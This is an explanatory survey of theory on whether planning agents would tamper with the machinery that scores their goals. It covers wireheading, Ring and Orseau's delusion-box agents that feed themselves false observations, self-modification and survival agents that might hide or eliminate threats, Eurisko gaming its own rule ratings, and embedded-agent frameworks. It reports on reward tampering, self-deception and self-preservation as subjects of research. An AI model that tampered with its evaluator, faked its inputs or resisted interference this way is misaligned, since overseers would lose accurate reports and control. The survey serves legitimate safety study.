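# Whether a planning agent would tamper with the physical machinery that evaluates its goals

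## How a goal calculation becomes part of the world it judges

In artificial intelligence, a planner is an agent that predicts the results of its possible actions, scores those results against a goal, and takes the action that leads to the best score. The physical device that calculates the scores is itself part of the world, so a planner with enough reach could alter it. Evaluator tampering means changing the device so that it computes a different score, such as the highest score for every outcome. Theorists have argued for about two decades over whether a planner would ever have a reason to do this. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) suggest in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to encounter the problem, in 2007, while designing Gödel machines, which are hypothetical programs that can rewrite any part of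 their own source code, including the part that holds the goal.

### The parts of a planner

A planner has four parts. The world model predicts what would follow from a sequence of actions. The search generates candidate sequences and keeps the promising ones. The evaluator scores each predicted future by how well it serves the goal. The actuators (motors, a screen, a network connection) carry out the chosen plan.

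Engineers already build such machines. Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026), in *H-JEPA*, trained one without a reward signal to steer a simulated four-legged robot through a maze. The system turns the current observation and an observation of the goal each into a list of numbers. Its world model predicts the list that a candidate sequence of actions would produce, its evaluator measures the squared distance from that prediction to the goal's list, and its search adjusts the actions to reduce the distance. The robot carries out the first actions, takes a new observation and plans again. Stacking three planners, each predicting further ahead than the one below and setting subgoals for it, raised the success rate in the maze from 18% to 73%.

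*Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) describes a similar loop in which the evaluator compares a predicted image with a goal image by averaging the squared differences over 256 patches of 1,280 numbers each. The goal image affects the choice of plan only through that average. Anyone who swapped the stored image or edited the formula would change what the machine works towards without changing its world model or search.

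Some designers have tried to protect the evaluator. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes a planner with a separate cost module, which outputs a single number for the agent's predicted "discomfort". The core of that module is "hard-wired and immutable", meaning that training does not change it, but a robot with the right tools could still physically alter the circuit.

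### Scores that arrive from outside

A reinforcement learner instead gets its score from the environment, which sends it a number, the reward, at each step. Its designers build it to make the total reward over time as large as possible. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook, a robot that collects empty cans receives +1 for each can and −3 whenever its battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue it. The path the reward takes to the agent is called the reward channel.

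The textbook treats the computation of reward as external to the agent, even when it happens inside the robot's own casing, because the reward defines the agent's task and so "must be beyond its ability to change arbitrarily". This is a rule for drawing the boundary between agent and environment in a model, and it does not prevent a physical robot from changing the computation. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a generally intelligent reinforcement learner has an incentive to bypass its reward sensor to get the maximum reward.

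This is usually called wireheading. The idea goes back to 1954, when James Olds and Peter Milner implanted electrodes in the brains of rats and let them switch on the current themselves. The rats pressed the button so compulsively that they neglected food and sleep. The word came later from the science-fiction writer Larry Niven.

An agent can be both a planner and a reinforcement learner if its evaluator adds up predicted rewards and it chooses the plan with the largest total. The maze robot judges success by a score it computes from its own predictions, whereas the can collector has to wait for a score from its environment.

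### Policies, utilities and expected values

A policy is the rule an agent uses to pick an action based on its history, which is everything it has done and observed so far. A utility function assigns each possible history or outcome a number for how good it is. An agent is rarely sure what its actions will cause, so it needs expected utility, which is the sum, over all possible results, of each result's utility times its probability.

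In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) gives the example of an armed police robot that sees a hitman aiming at a victim. Each man may end up dead, wounded or unhurt, which makes nine outcomes. Hibbard gives them utilities from 0 (both dead) to 1 (both unhurt), with the victim's fate weighing more heavily than the hitman's. If the robot shoots, the most likely outcome is a dead hitman and an unhurt victim, which has a utility of 0.8 and a probability of 0.7. Multiplying each outcome's utility by its probability and adding the results gives 0.764 for shooting and 0.36 for not shooting, so the robot shoots.

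Most agents act more than once, and their designers have to decide how much the distant future counts. The standard device is a discount factor, written γ, a number between 0 and 1 by which utility loses weight with each step into the future. If u(h₁) is the utility of the history at the first step, u(h₂) at the second and so on, the utility of a whole future is

U = u(h₁) + γ·u(h₂) + γ²·u(h₃) + … = Σ γᵗ⁻¹·u(hₜ), summed over t = 1, 2, 3, …

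When γ is 0.9, a step twenty places later counts for about an eighth as much. If no step can score more than 1, the sum cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 in this case. A function that returns 1 at every step reaches this maximum no matter what happens. An agent's expected utility under a policy is the average of U over all the futures the policy might lead to, weighted by the probability the agent assigns to each. An optimal policy makes this average as high as possible.

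AIXI, Marcus Hutter's ideal agent, takes this scheme to its limit. It considers every computer program that could be generating its observations and rewards, and gives each a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, so that simpler explanations count for more. It discards the programs that conflict with what it has seen, and picks the action with the highest expected reward over those that remain. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, call AIXI "dualistic" because it is separate from its environment and interacts with it only through actions, observations and rewards. They compare it to a person playing a video game, who has to understand the game but not their own brain. AIXI is also uncomputable, so no real computer can run it, and because it considers only computable environments, none of them can contain AIXI itself. It can work out that seizing the button behind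 its rewards would increase its reward, because the button is part of the environment, but it can't represent a plan to rewrite its own calculation.

Real machines are embedded agents, meaning that their code, memory and computation are part of the world they act on. Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019) point out in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* that the clean boundary around AIXI is a strong assumption that does not hold for anything physical.

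### The rule and the device

An embedded agent's utility function is distinct from its evaluator, although theorists usually treat the two as one. The utility function is a piece of mathematics, so nobody can tamper with it, just as nobody can change the square of seven by altering a calculator. The evaluator is the physical code or hardware inside the agent that computes the utility function. It occupies memory, draws current, and can break. When researchers write that an agent "changes its utility function", the physical change is in the evaluator, which starts computing a different function.

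Removing the reward channel therefore does not settle whether a planner would tamper with its goal evaluation. Without the channel, the planner has no incoming signal to seize, but something inside it still produces the number it uses to compare futures, and that number determines which plan the actuators carry out. The maze robot cannot reach the computer that measures its distance from the goal, but a more capable planner with network access and a good model of its own workings might be able to.

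*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a generally intelligent agent that plays chess through a text interface. The agent submits moves as strings, such as "Knight F3", and receives a description of the game and a reward between 0 and 1. The reward depends on whether its move was legal and whether either side has just won. The designer hopes the agent will look for good moves, but because of a bug in the interface, submitting the string `setAgentUtility("return 1")` replaces the agent's utility function with one that returns 1 for every history. Whether the agent would submit that string depends on how it scores a future in which its utility function has already been replaced.

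This agent has a reward channel, and its original utility function returns the latest reward, but the bug depends on neither. If the function instead read the description of the board and returned 1 for a won game and 0 for anything else, there would be no reward signal, but the same string would still overwrite the function.

The chess agent has three targets within reach. One is the evaluator, which the string replaces outright.

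The agent could also tamper with the evaluator's inputs. It could leave its utility function alone and alter the chess program to report wins that never took place. Theorists have isolated this input tampering by imagining a "delusion box" that lets an agent rewrite its own observations. An input can also come from the agent's own memory. Majha and colleagues describe a cleaning robot whose score depends on how tidy it believes the room to be. If that belief is stored in memory that the robot can edit, the robot can record that the room is clean.

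The remaining target is the rest of the agent's code, such as its search or its world model. Changes to this code can be harmless or useful, for example when they make the search faster. A Gödel machine makes only changes that it has proved will raise its expected utility. But such changes can also alter an agent's behaviour as thoroughly as a change of goal. Everitt and colleagues point out that any policy is optimal for some utility function, namely one that assigns the highest value exactly when the latest action is the one the policy prescribes. An agent that rewrites its policy may therefore act as if it had rewritten its goals, even though its evaluator is intact.

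Writers disagree about which of these to call wireheading. Everitt and colleagues use the word for an agent that subverts the evidence or reward coming from its environment, and do not count the chess agent's trick. Majha and colleagues use it for an agent that corrupts its own internal structure to obtain maximal reward. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) uses it for any manipulation of the apparatus that measures reward. An argument that rules out wireheading in one of these senses may not rule it out in the others.

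### What the dispute is about

The question, then, is this: when does an optimal plan, by the agent's own way of scoring plans, include changing the evaluator?

The word "optimal" excludes accidents. A Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer has modified itself, but not because the damage scored well. The phrase "the agent's own way of scoring plans" excludes the designer's wishes, since the highest-scoring plan may horrify the designer. It also covers more than the utility function. Two chess agents may start with the same function but differ in whether they use their current function or their later one to score a future in which the function has been replaced.

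In their work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase its reward. The same test applies to a planner, with the plan's score in place of the reward. The chess agent meets the first condition because the bug lets it replace its utility function. To test the second, we can compare two plans with identical chess moves, one of which also replaces the utility function, and check whether that plan ever scores higher.

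Theorists have given four main answers. Some hold that a planning agent will often tamper with its evaluator, and that almost any agent able to reach its own goal machinery is at risk of self-deception, with or without a reward signal. Others propose defining the goal by something outside the machine, so that altering the evaluator brings the agent no closer to the goal. A third group argues that a planner has no motive to tamper if it judges every imagined future by its current goals, including futures in which its evaluator has changed. A fourth group rejects the premise because they think an agent that ranks all possible futures by an explicit score is the wrong model of the systems in question.

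## The case that agents without a reward signal will still deceive themselves

Two companion papers from 2011 make the pessimistic case. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau compare four idealised agents modelled on AIXI that differ only in what they value and how they weigh the future. Three have no reward channel, but Ring and Orseau argue that two of those three would still feed themselves false observations if they could. Like AIXI, the agents are uncomputable. Ring and Orseau accept this because only an uncomputable agent is guaranteed to find the best strategy, so poor reasoning cannot explain the self-deception.

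### The delusion box

The delusion box stands for any mechanism that lets an agent modify its own inputs before they reach it. At each step the agent's action has two parts: an ordinary action on the world and a short program for the box. The world produces an observation, the box runs the program on it, and the agent receives the result. At first the box passes observations through unchanged. The rest of the world has no access to the program, so it cannot react to it.

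The agent has to discover the box by exploring, and Ring and Orseau assume that it has already explored enough to be as confident as their arguments require. It then knows that it programmed the box, can predict what the box will output, and is not mistaken about anything. If it uses the box, it does so because its utility function takes observations as input and faked observations can score as well as real ones.

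The four agents are defined as follows, with m standing for a fixed number of steps.

| Agent | Utility of a history | Weight on future steps |
|---|---|---|
| Reward seeker | The latest reward, between 0 and 1 | 1 for each of the next m steps, then 0 |
| Goal seeker | 1 at the step when the observations so far satisfy the goal, otherwise 0 | Halves with each step |
| Prediction seeker | 1 if the agent correctly predicts its next observation, otherwise 0 | 1 for each of the next m steps, then 0 |
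| Knowledge seeker | −ρ(h), where ρ(h) is the total prior weight of all environments that fit the history h | 1 at step m, 0 at every other step |

The reward seeker is an ordinary reinforcement learner, and its case is the simplest. Let P be its probability that the box exists and r the average reward it expects without the box. If it programs the box to show a reward of 1 at every step, it can expect at least P per step. If it abstains, it gets r in the worlds that contain a box. Ring and Orseau generously allow it the maximum reward of 1 in the worlds that do not, which makes abstaining worth at most P·r + (1 − P). Using the box is therefore better once

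P > P·r + (1 − P), which simplifies to P > 1/(2 − r).

When r is 0.6, the threshold is 1/1.4, or about 0.71. It is 0.5 for an agent that averages 0 without the box and about 0.91 for one that averages 0.9. The agent may well start earlier. If it expects an average of 0.6 whether or not the box exists, the box is the better choice as soon as P passes 0.6.

The goal seeker has no reward to overwrite, but the same kind of comparison applies. Suppose that three faked observations would satisfy its goal, while achieving the goal in the world takes eight steps. Since utility halves with each step, faking is worth at least P × 2⁻³, or P/8, and the real achievement is worth at most 2⁻⁸, or 1/256. Faking is better once P exceeds 1/32, which is about 0.03. In general the threshold is

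P > 2^(n − l),

where n is the length of the shortest string of observations that satisfies the goal and l is the number of steps to the real goal. Take a version of the chess agent that Everitt and colleagues describe, with a utility function that returns 1 when the board description shows a won game. One faked description would be enough. If a real win takes 30 moves, the threshold is 2⁻²⁹, or about one in 537 million.

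These thresholds are tiny largely because the discounting is steep. If the discount factor were 0.99 instead of 0.5, a goal seeker that needs three steps to fake its goal and eight to reach it would have to be about 95% sure of the box before faking was certain to be the better plan. But the formula assumes that the agent will reach its real goal if it tries. If it has only a one in two chance of winning the chess game, the threshold halves. A patient agent with a hard goal would therefore still have a reason to use the box, since faking a win is more reliable than trying to win.

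The prediction seeker uses the box because a faked world is easier to predict. Each wrong prediction rules out at least half, by weight, of the environments that still fit the agent's history. If describing the true environment takes a program of 1,000 bits, its prior weight is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and the agent makes about 1,000 errors before it has learned that environment. But it can learn that there is a box without learning everything else, and this takes fewer errors because the environments that contain a box have more combined weight than any one of them. If their combined weight is 2⁻²⁰, about 20 errors are enough. The agent then programs the box to output something predictable, such as an endless run of zeros, and stops making errors.

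The reward seeker can overwrite only the reward, so it still sees the world as it is. The goal seeker and the prediction seeker have to replace their observations, and so lose accurate information about the world. Ring and Orseau think this is closer to what drugs do to people. They also note that building the agent as a Gödel machine would not help, because using the box does raise its expected utility.

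### Why the knowledge seeker abstains

The knowledge seeker's utility, −ρ(h), rises as its history rules out more environments. Faked observations rule out very few. The agent wrote the box's program, so every environment that contains a box would produce the same output, and watching it cannot eliminate any of them. With the weights used above, an agent that watches only its box can never get ρ below 2⁻²⁰, whereas real observations could bring it down towards 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Ring and Orseau conclude that the agent will not use the box consistently. They argue this for a version that already knows the true environment when it forecasts its observations, and they expect the learning version to end up behaving the same way.

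In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Orseau gives the intuition for why a knowledge-seeking agent cannot satisfy its goal by faking. The agent cannot put new knowledge into its environment, because it already knows what it would be putting there. Orseau suspects, but is not sure, that knowledge seeking may be the only non-trivial utility function that cannot be faked. If so, almost any goal that people might want to give a machine would be open to self-deception.

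Orseau says in the same interview that even the exception, the 2011 knowledge seeker, works only in deterministic environments, where the same actions always lead to the same observations. In other environments it may mistake noise for information and stare at a detuned television for ever, which Orseau says one could well call self-delusion. At the time, Orseau, Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter were finishing a paper on a successor that handles random environments and does not have this defect.

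### Mortality and the survival agent

So far the agents risk nothing by using the box, because nothing in the world can harm them. Ring and Orseau then drop this assumption. They place the agent's code inside the environment, which can read and write it, while an imaginary, infinitely fast computer outside the environment runs whatever the code currently is. In later work, Orseau and Ring also moved the computation inside. The agent's action gets a third part, a proposed text for its own code at the next step, and the environment sends back the code that will actually run, which may differ from the proposal. Ring and Orseau call an agent mortal if a change to its code could leave it unable to optimise its utility function.

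The fifth agent, included for comparison, is the survival agent, which gets a utility of 1 at every step at which its code is identical to the original, and 0 otherwise. It explores only as far as seems safe. In one possible environment, action 1 is harmless but action 0 deletes the agent's code for one step and restores it on the next. Once the agent considers this environment likely enough, it will never try action 0 again. If action 0 later becomes harmless or even useful, the agent will not find out.

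Ring and Orseau argue that a reward seeker with a delusion box behaves just like this survival agent. They consider a special case in which the agent's code can only be the original or a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and always makes the box show a reward of 0. While the original code is running, the agent sets the box to show a reward of 1. The reward, like the survival agent's utility, is therefore 1 exactly when the code is intact, so the two agents choose the same actions if they have the same horizon.

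A self-deceiving agent would not necessarily look like the rats with electrodes, which neglected food and sleep. If it is far-sighted and depends on its delusion box, it has good reason to look after itself. Ring and Orseau suggest that the goal seeker might first look for a safe state in which to use the box undisturbed, which it could reach by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats. Or it might pursue its real goal, if that is not too dangerous. The prediction seeker faces a harder choice, because it needs information about the world to stay alive, but real observations bring prediction errors. The knowledge seeker also has to survive to learn, but survival alone earns it no utility, so it does not become a survival agent.

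The equivalence depends heavily on there being only two possible programs. Suppose we add a third that only sets the box to show a reward of 1. If nothing threatens the agent, this program earns full reward for ever. A reward seeker would then be indifferent between running it and running the original code, but a survival agent would count the switch as death. Ring and Orseau say that real reinforcement learners could also behave like survival agents "under reasonable circumstances". That seems plausible where there are dangers that only an intelligent agent could avoid, since the third program could not defend itself, but the equivalence does not hold for reward seekers in general.

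### The Simpleton Gambit

In the companion paper *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, Orseau and Ring (2011) use a thought experiment called the Simpleton Gambit to discuss whether agents would modify themselves to their own detriment by becoming simpletons. The environment in this paper can read the agent's code but cannot write it, so only the agent can make changes.

The *Simpleton Gambit* entry in the wiki of LessWrong, an online forum, describes an offer that gives an agent a larger reward than any other action would, but only if it modifies itself so that it can never again do anything except some default action. An agent that maximises utility accepts, because accepting yields the highest utility. If it has misjudged the offer, it ends up with very little and can no longer act to recover.

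An agent does not need a reward channel to accept the bargain. *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (Yampolskiy, 2014) reports Orseau and Ring's finding that goal-seeking and knowledge-seeking agents will change their code under pressure from the environment, while the survival agent will not. A goal seeker might agree because it can reach its goal only once. If the offer guarantees the goal, the agent loses nothing it values by being useless afterwards.

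An agent that accepts the gambit may well destroy its evaluator, but it does so in exchange for something its existing utility function rates highly, such as achieving its goal. The simpleton's code does not have to award high scores to anything and may not compute scores at all. The gambit therefore shows that a planner can have a reason to give up its goal machinery, which is different from having a reason to make that machinery report success.

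### From false observations to an altered evaluator

Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" supported by "arguments", not theorems with proofs. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, agrees that the arguments are not complete proofs, even though they are written formally. Later citations can make the results sound firmer. *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* (2025) cites Orseau and Ring for the claim that safety analyses "document" reward hacking and self-termination in self-modifying agents, but the 2011 work is entirely theoretical and reports no observed cases of either.

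The assumption about exploration also matters, because the thresholds describe what an agent does once it is confident enough that it has a box, not whether it will become that confident. In Ring and Orseau's own example, the survival agent gives up an action for good after judging it too dangerous, an argument that uses a proof technique first developed for AIXI. An agent that stopped exploring early might never discover its box. This is little reassurance about a capable machine, which would probably already know that cameras can be covered and files edited.

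A more serious limit is that the goal seeker's utility function takes only observations as input. A designer who wants a door closed has to give this agent the goal of receiving observations of a closed door, which it can get from a picture held in front of the camera. In that sense the agent does what its utility function rewards, and the designer made the mistake. Hibbard proposes computing utility from a learned model of the world instead, so that an agent gains nothing by blocking its own view. Ring and Orseau's arguments do not cover such utility functions.

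Ring and Orseau's arguments do not establish evaluator tampering either. They say the box stands for real shortcuts such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers the reward. This is a fair comparison for a reward seeker, because that hardware produces part of what the agent observes. A goal seeker's evaluator takes the observations as input, so the box can change that input but not the function the evaluator computes.

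When Ring and Orseau let agents rewrite their own code, their formula gives a goal seeker no reason to change its utility function. The agent uses the altered code to predict what it would do in a possible future, but it scores the resulting history with the utility function in its original code. If the chess agent replaced its utility function with one that always returns 1, those future 1s would add nothing to the value of the plan. The plan's value depends on whether the observations would satisfy the original function, and the agent can arrange that by faking a won game. So a goal seeker of this design would deceive itself about the board and leave its evaluator alone. It would even have a reason to protect the evaluator if damage to it might interrupt the faking before the win appeared.

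### Direct access to the goal code

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, treats access to the goal code as a separate threat from the delusion box, which he discusses as "indirect wireheading". Some of the dangers Yampolskiy lists need a reward channel, such as a machine simulating the press of its reward button, but others do not. A machine might replace a complicated goal with some state of the universe that would occur anyway. It might raise the score for an action from one point to a million, and eventually spend all its time adjusting scores. It might also revise the concepts it uses to describe the world so that part of its goal no longer applies to anything.

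Yampolskiy's historical example is Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s to make discoveries in many fields by changing its own heuristics and goals. Lenat would leave it running overnight and often find it "dead" in the morning. It had modified its rules of judgement so that making no errors counted as highly as making productive discoveries, and it met the new standard by doing nothing. Another time, a rule arose that did nothing but find highly rated rules and list itself among their proposers, which earned it a very high rating. Lenat responded by separating the code that scored Eurisko's work from the code that Eurisko could modify.

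Eurisko shows that a program can corrupt its own evaluator without a reward signal, but it is weaker evidence about planners. In Lenat's account, Eurisko changed the rule and then found that idleness satisfied it. Nothing in the account suggests that Eurisko made the change because it had predicted the idle night.

Yampolskiy expects Lenat's remedy to work for early systems but to backfire with superintelligent ones, which could break the protection, get a third party to break it or pressure their designers. Letting the agent edit its goal code but resetting the code after a short time is no better, because the agent could keep making temporary edits. These objections concern how an agent would get at its evaluator, and they assume that it has a reason to try.

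By 2013 many researchers believed that a planning agent would not tamper with the machinery that evaluates its goals, because an agent that can predict the effects of changing its goals would see that the change does not serve the goals it has. Yampolskiy replies mainly that such an agent would still make mistakes. Even if it judged the consequences of these changes correctly 99% of the time, which would be superhuman, one in a hundred of its decisions to modify itself would be wrong, and a machine that makes trillions of decisions per second would go astray almost immediately. But few of those trillions of decisions need concern its goal code, and some of the errors would be rejections of harmless changes. The risk of accidents is still real, but an accident does not show that tampering was ever part of the best plan.

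Yampolskiy also suggests a motive. An agent that fully understood its own design might realise that, whatever its particular goal, its "meta-goal" is to fulfil goals in general, and it could then switch to easier goals. The delusion box argument lacks a motive, and this would supply one, since a planner with such a meta-goal would gain by rewriting its evaluator. However, Yampolskiy offers it only as a possibility and does not derive it from a model of an agent. The goal seeker in Ring and Orseau's formula has no such meta-goal. It gets utility when its observations satisfy one particular function, and nothing for satisfying an easier one. The meta-goal would affect its choices only if somebody built the agent to maximise whatever its evaluator will output in the future.

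## The proposal to define the goal from outside the machine

An agent can alter a device that computes its goal, but not a mathematical definition of that goal. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, use this difference to define the best possible agent for a world that computes the agent and can modify or destroy it. The utility function is part of their definition and need not appear anywhere in the agent. They start with an agent separate from its world and move its parts into the world one at a time.

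### Moving the agent into the world

The proposal starts by combining two earlier ideas. Shane Legg measured a policy's intelligence by its expected reward across all computable environments, giving simpler ones more weight. AIXI scores highest on this measure, but a machine built to match it would compute for ever and never act. Stuart Russell asked instead which program does best on a particular machine with limited time and memory. At each step the machine runs the program for a fixed time, such as a hundredth of a second. If the program has not produced an action by then, the machine carries out a default one.

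Orseau and Ring combine these ideas and let the program rewrite itself. At each step it outputs an action and the program that will run next, which might be a copy of itself with the latest observation written into it. It has to do this within fixed limits on computing steps and memory. The best agent is the initial program with the highest expected utility. The designer compares whole programs once, before the agent starts, whereas AIXI compares actions at every step. No computer can compare the programs in general, although an ordinary computer could run the best one.

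Space embedding then puts the program and its memory inside the environment. As with Ring and Orseau's mortal agents, the environment decides which program runs next, and an imaginary device outside the environment runs it. Actions and observations no longer need a separate channel, because the environment can read and write the agent's memory directly. Such an agent could in principle predict that people will give it new sensors or more efficient code. Orseau and Ring point out that AIXI and the Gödel machine, as defined, cannot make that prediction.

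An environment that can read an agent's code can give the agent low rewards because of that code, regardless of how it acts. Orseau and Ring note that for every reinforcement learner, there is an environment that gives that agent a reward of 0 at every step and gives all other agents a reward of 1. The environment could do this by holding a copy of the agent's program and checking for a match. A program with one extra instruction that does nothing would behave identically and still get full reward. This cannot happen to an agent outside its environment, because the environment receives only the agent's actions and must respond the same way to any two agents that act alike.

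Therefore, no reinforcement learner can match or beat every other one in every environment, even in the long run. Which program is best depends on how likely each environment is. An agent's score can depend on how its code is written, including its evaluator's code, as well as on what it does.

The final step, space-time embedding, removes the outside device. The environment now runs the agent's program, much as the physics of a circuit runs the software on a real computer. Orseau and Ring no longer need a separate time limit, because the environment determines how much computing the agent gets. The agent's actions can also affect the hardware it runs on, so it could improve or wreck its own processor.

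### The value equation

At this point actions, observations and programs have merged into a single sequence of agent states, π₁, π₂, π₃ and so on. The designers write π₁, and the environment produces every later state. The value of the sequence up to step t − 1 is

V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) · [γₜ·u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)], summed over all possible next states πₜ.

The best agent, π*, is the first program π₁ that has the highest value V(π₁) among all programs of at most l bits. The symbols have these meanings:

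- ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) is the probability that the environment produces the state πₜ next, given all the states so far.
- γₜ is the discount, or the weight of step t. The weights of all the steps add up to 1.
- u(π₁…πₜ) is the utility, between 0 and 1, of the whole sequence of states up to step t.
- V(π₁…πₜ), on the right-hand side, is the value of everything after step t, worked out by the same formula.
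- l is the limit on the length of the first program, which stands for the number of bits that the programmers are prepared to write.

Without the length limit, the best first program might be infinitely long. The limit applies only to π₁, so the agent may grow afterwards.

The equation is simpler than it looks. Leuenberger (2017), in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, rewrites it as an ordinary expected sum, with the further simplification that utility depends only on the latest state. Without that simplification, the sum is

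V(π₁) = the expected value of γ₂·u(π₁π₂) + γ₃·u(π₁π₂π₃) + …

This is the discounted sum that an ordinary planner maximises, with agent states in place of a history of actions and observations. But the equation has no step where the agent chooses an action. The only maximisation is over π₁, and after that the probabilities in ρ cover everything that happens, including whatever the agent "decides". Orseau and Ring conclude that whoever writes the first program makes the genuine choice, and add that the programmers are part of the environment too.

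The name "agent state" is also imprecise, because the boundary between the agent and its surroundings may blur or disappear once they start to interact. Orseau and Ring therefore suggest thinking of πₜ as a window onto whichever part of the world the utility function evaluates. After the first step, that window can cover the entire environment.

### An agent with a heart

Orseau and Ring illustrate the equation with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all update by the same rule. In the best-known example, John Conway's Game of Life, each cell is either live or dead, and its next state depends on its own state and those of its eight neighbours. The agent begins as a square of cells, measuring 100 by 100 if l is 10,000 bits. The cells around it can be in any state.

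The square contains a particular pattern that Orseau and Ring call the agent's heart. Utility is 1 at each step while the heart survives and 0 once it is gone. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, can destroy the heart if they hit it. The best initial square is the one whose heart survives for the largest expected number of steps.

Suppose an unprotected heart has a 1% chance of being destroyed at each step, and a square that can detect and dodge gliders reduces this to 0.1%. The unprotected heart survives for about 100 steps on average and the protected one for about 1,000, so the square that dodges gliders is the better agent. If l is large enough, the best square may have to learn about its surroundings and respond to them intelligently.

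The survival agent in Orseau and Ring's earlier work had to keep its entire code unchanged. The heart agent can rewrite everything except its heart, and both the agent and the heart may move away from their original cells. Orseau and Ring stress that the utility function and the discount define the best program but are "not necessarily represented within" it, so nothing in the square has to represent the rule that survival is worth 1. The best square could contain only well-placed reflexes and no evaluator.

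### What this means for tampering

Orseau and Ring do not apply their equation to evaluator tampering, so the following example is an inference from their paper. Suppose the square also contains a few cells that record whether the heart is in danger, and the agent uses this record to decide when to dodge. The agent could permanently set the record to "safe". This would not raise its utility, because u depends on the heart and not on the record. It would also stop the agent from dodging, which would cut the heart's expected survival from about 1,000 steps to about 100. The best initial program would therefore leave the record alone, unless it had a better use for those cells.

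No physical change can alter the standard in this example, because the standard is not stored anywhere. The same reasoning applies to the delusion box. If the utility function depends on the world beyond the agent's inputs, a false observation does not change the part of the world that determines utility.

However, defining a goal from outside the machine does not help if the goal is a fact about the machine's own reading. If the designer had defined utility by the record instead of the heart, the best program would set the record to "safe" at once and then guard it. Leuenberger's use of the equation comes close to this, because it treats a person's brain state as the agent state and defines utility as the pleasure minus the suffering in the brain at that moment. A brain locked into intense pleasure would then score very well.

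A more basic difficulty is that the equation ranks programs but does not affect what they do. Designers who could solve it would run π*. Since they cannot, they might build a planner with a world model in place of ρ and an evaluator in place of u. That evaluator would be a physical device, and the planner would not use V(π₁) to score a future in which it has altered the device. A planner built to maximise the number its device will show would alter the device, even though the equation gives such a planner a low value.

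*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) proposes a goal that is defined from outside the machine and needs a substitute inside it. The paper models an agent as part of a world like the Game of Life, with the agent's inputs, outputs and internal state all stored in cells. External reward is optional. The goal, "interactivity", measures how much the agent's past behaviour helps to predict its future behaviour. More exactly, it is the length of the shortest program that produces the future behaviour, minus the length of the shortest program that does so when given the past behaviour.

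That quantity is uncomputable in general, and even a finite machine would need more resources than it has to calculate it exactly. Lewandowski and colleagues therefore train their agent on an estimate, which compares the errors of a predictor that stops learning with those of one that continues. They tested it with an agent that observed only its own actions. A deep linear network kept the estimate high by producing a changing wave of actions, but a network with more usual nonlinear layers could not sustain it. The agent did not rewrite its evaluator, but its training signal came from its own predictor, so anything that distorted the predictor would have distorted the goal the agent pursued.

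### Objections to the framework

Hibbard sees the framework's generality as both a strength and a weakness. It can express any way of embedding an agent in a world and any way the agent might change, but it gives no method for calculating ρ. AIXI calculates probabilities from its observations, but Orseau and Ring merge observations into the agent's state and assume nothing about what the agent observes. They admit that "we greatly lack insight into ρ", that is, into the universe we live in. Hibbard concludes that the framework cannot be the basis of a solution for agents that are embedded and evolving.

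Hibbard instead proposes an agent that learns a model of its own value calculations. It looks at how its past actions affected the values it computed, and picks the action with the highest predicted value. It could learn that more computing power is useful, as it is for a chess program, whose rating rises with the depth of its search.

This brings back a version of the original problem, because an agent that predicts its own value calculations may find ways to inflate them. In Hibbard's design the utility function is based on human values, so the agent could gain by making people easier to please. To prevent this, Hibbard adds a test that scores the same outcomes twice, by people's values before the action and by their values afterwards. The agent gets no credit for an action that raises the score by changing the people.

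Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, make a similar objection to Orseau and Ring's framework. They accept that it seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but it assumes so little that they are not convinced it is a useful theory of intelligence. The objection is strong where tampering is concerned, because until somebody specifies ρ and u, nothing follows about whether the best program has an evaluator, let alone whether it would leave one intact. Orseau and Ring concede that for narrow AI their framework may be a step backward from Russell's, since it hides the loop of action and observation and makes an agent's actions harder to reason about.

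### Later attempts to embed AIXI

Later theorists have mostly kept AIXI's structure and tried to fit the agent inside its world. This has let them prove more, but none of the AIXI variants below treats the evaluator as a physical device that the agent or its environment could alter.

One obstacle is that AIXI, being uncomputable, cannot properly model a world that contains another AIXI. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) propose a way round this in *Reflective Oracles*. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "is the probability that this program outputs 1 greater than p?", where the program may consult the same oracle. A program could try to create a paradox by asking whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half, then doing the opposite of what the answer implies. The oracle avoids this by answering at random when the probability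 is exactly p. If it answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, without contradiction.

Reflective AIXI is a version of AIXI whose possible environments can use such an oracle. It can run on a machine with the same oracle, so it can consider worlds that contain agents as powerful as itself. Demski and Garrabrant say reflective oracles let theorists reason about agents in the same way as other parts of the environment. But this does not put the agent's own evaluator into the world. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) formally defines agents of this kind and treats their actions as "only *contextual*", meaning that the environment receives them as inputs and does not generate them.

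Wyeth and Hutter think highly of reflective AIXI, partly because a program with unlimited time could approximate it ever more closely. In their view, its serious limitation is that it still assumes unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would treat improvements to itself.

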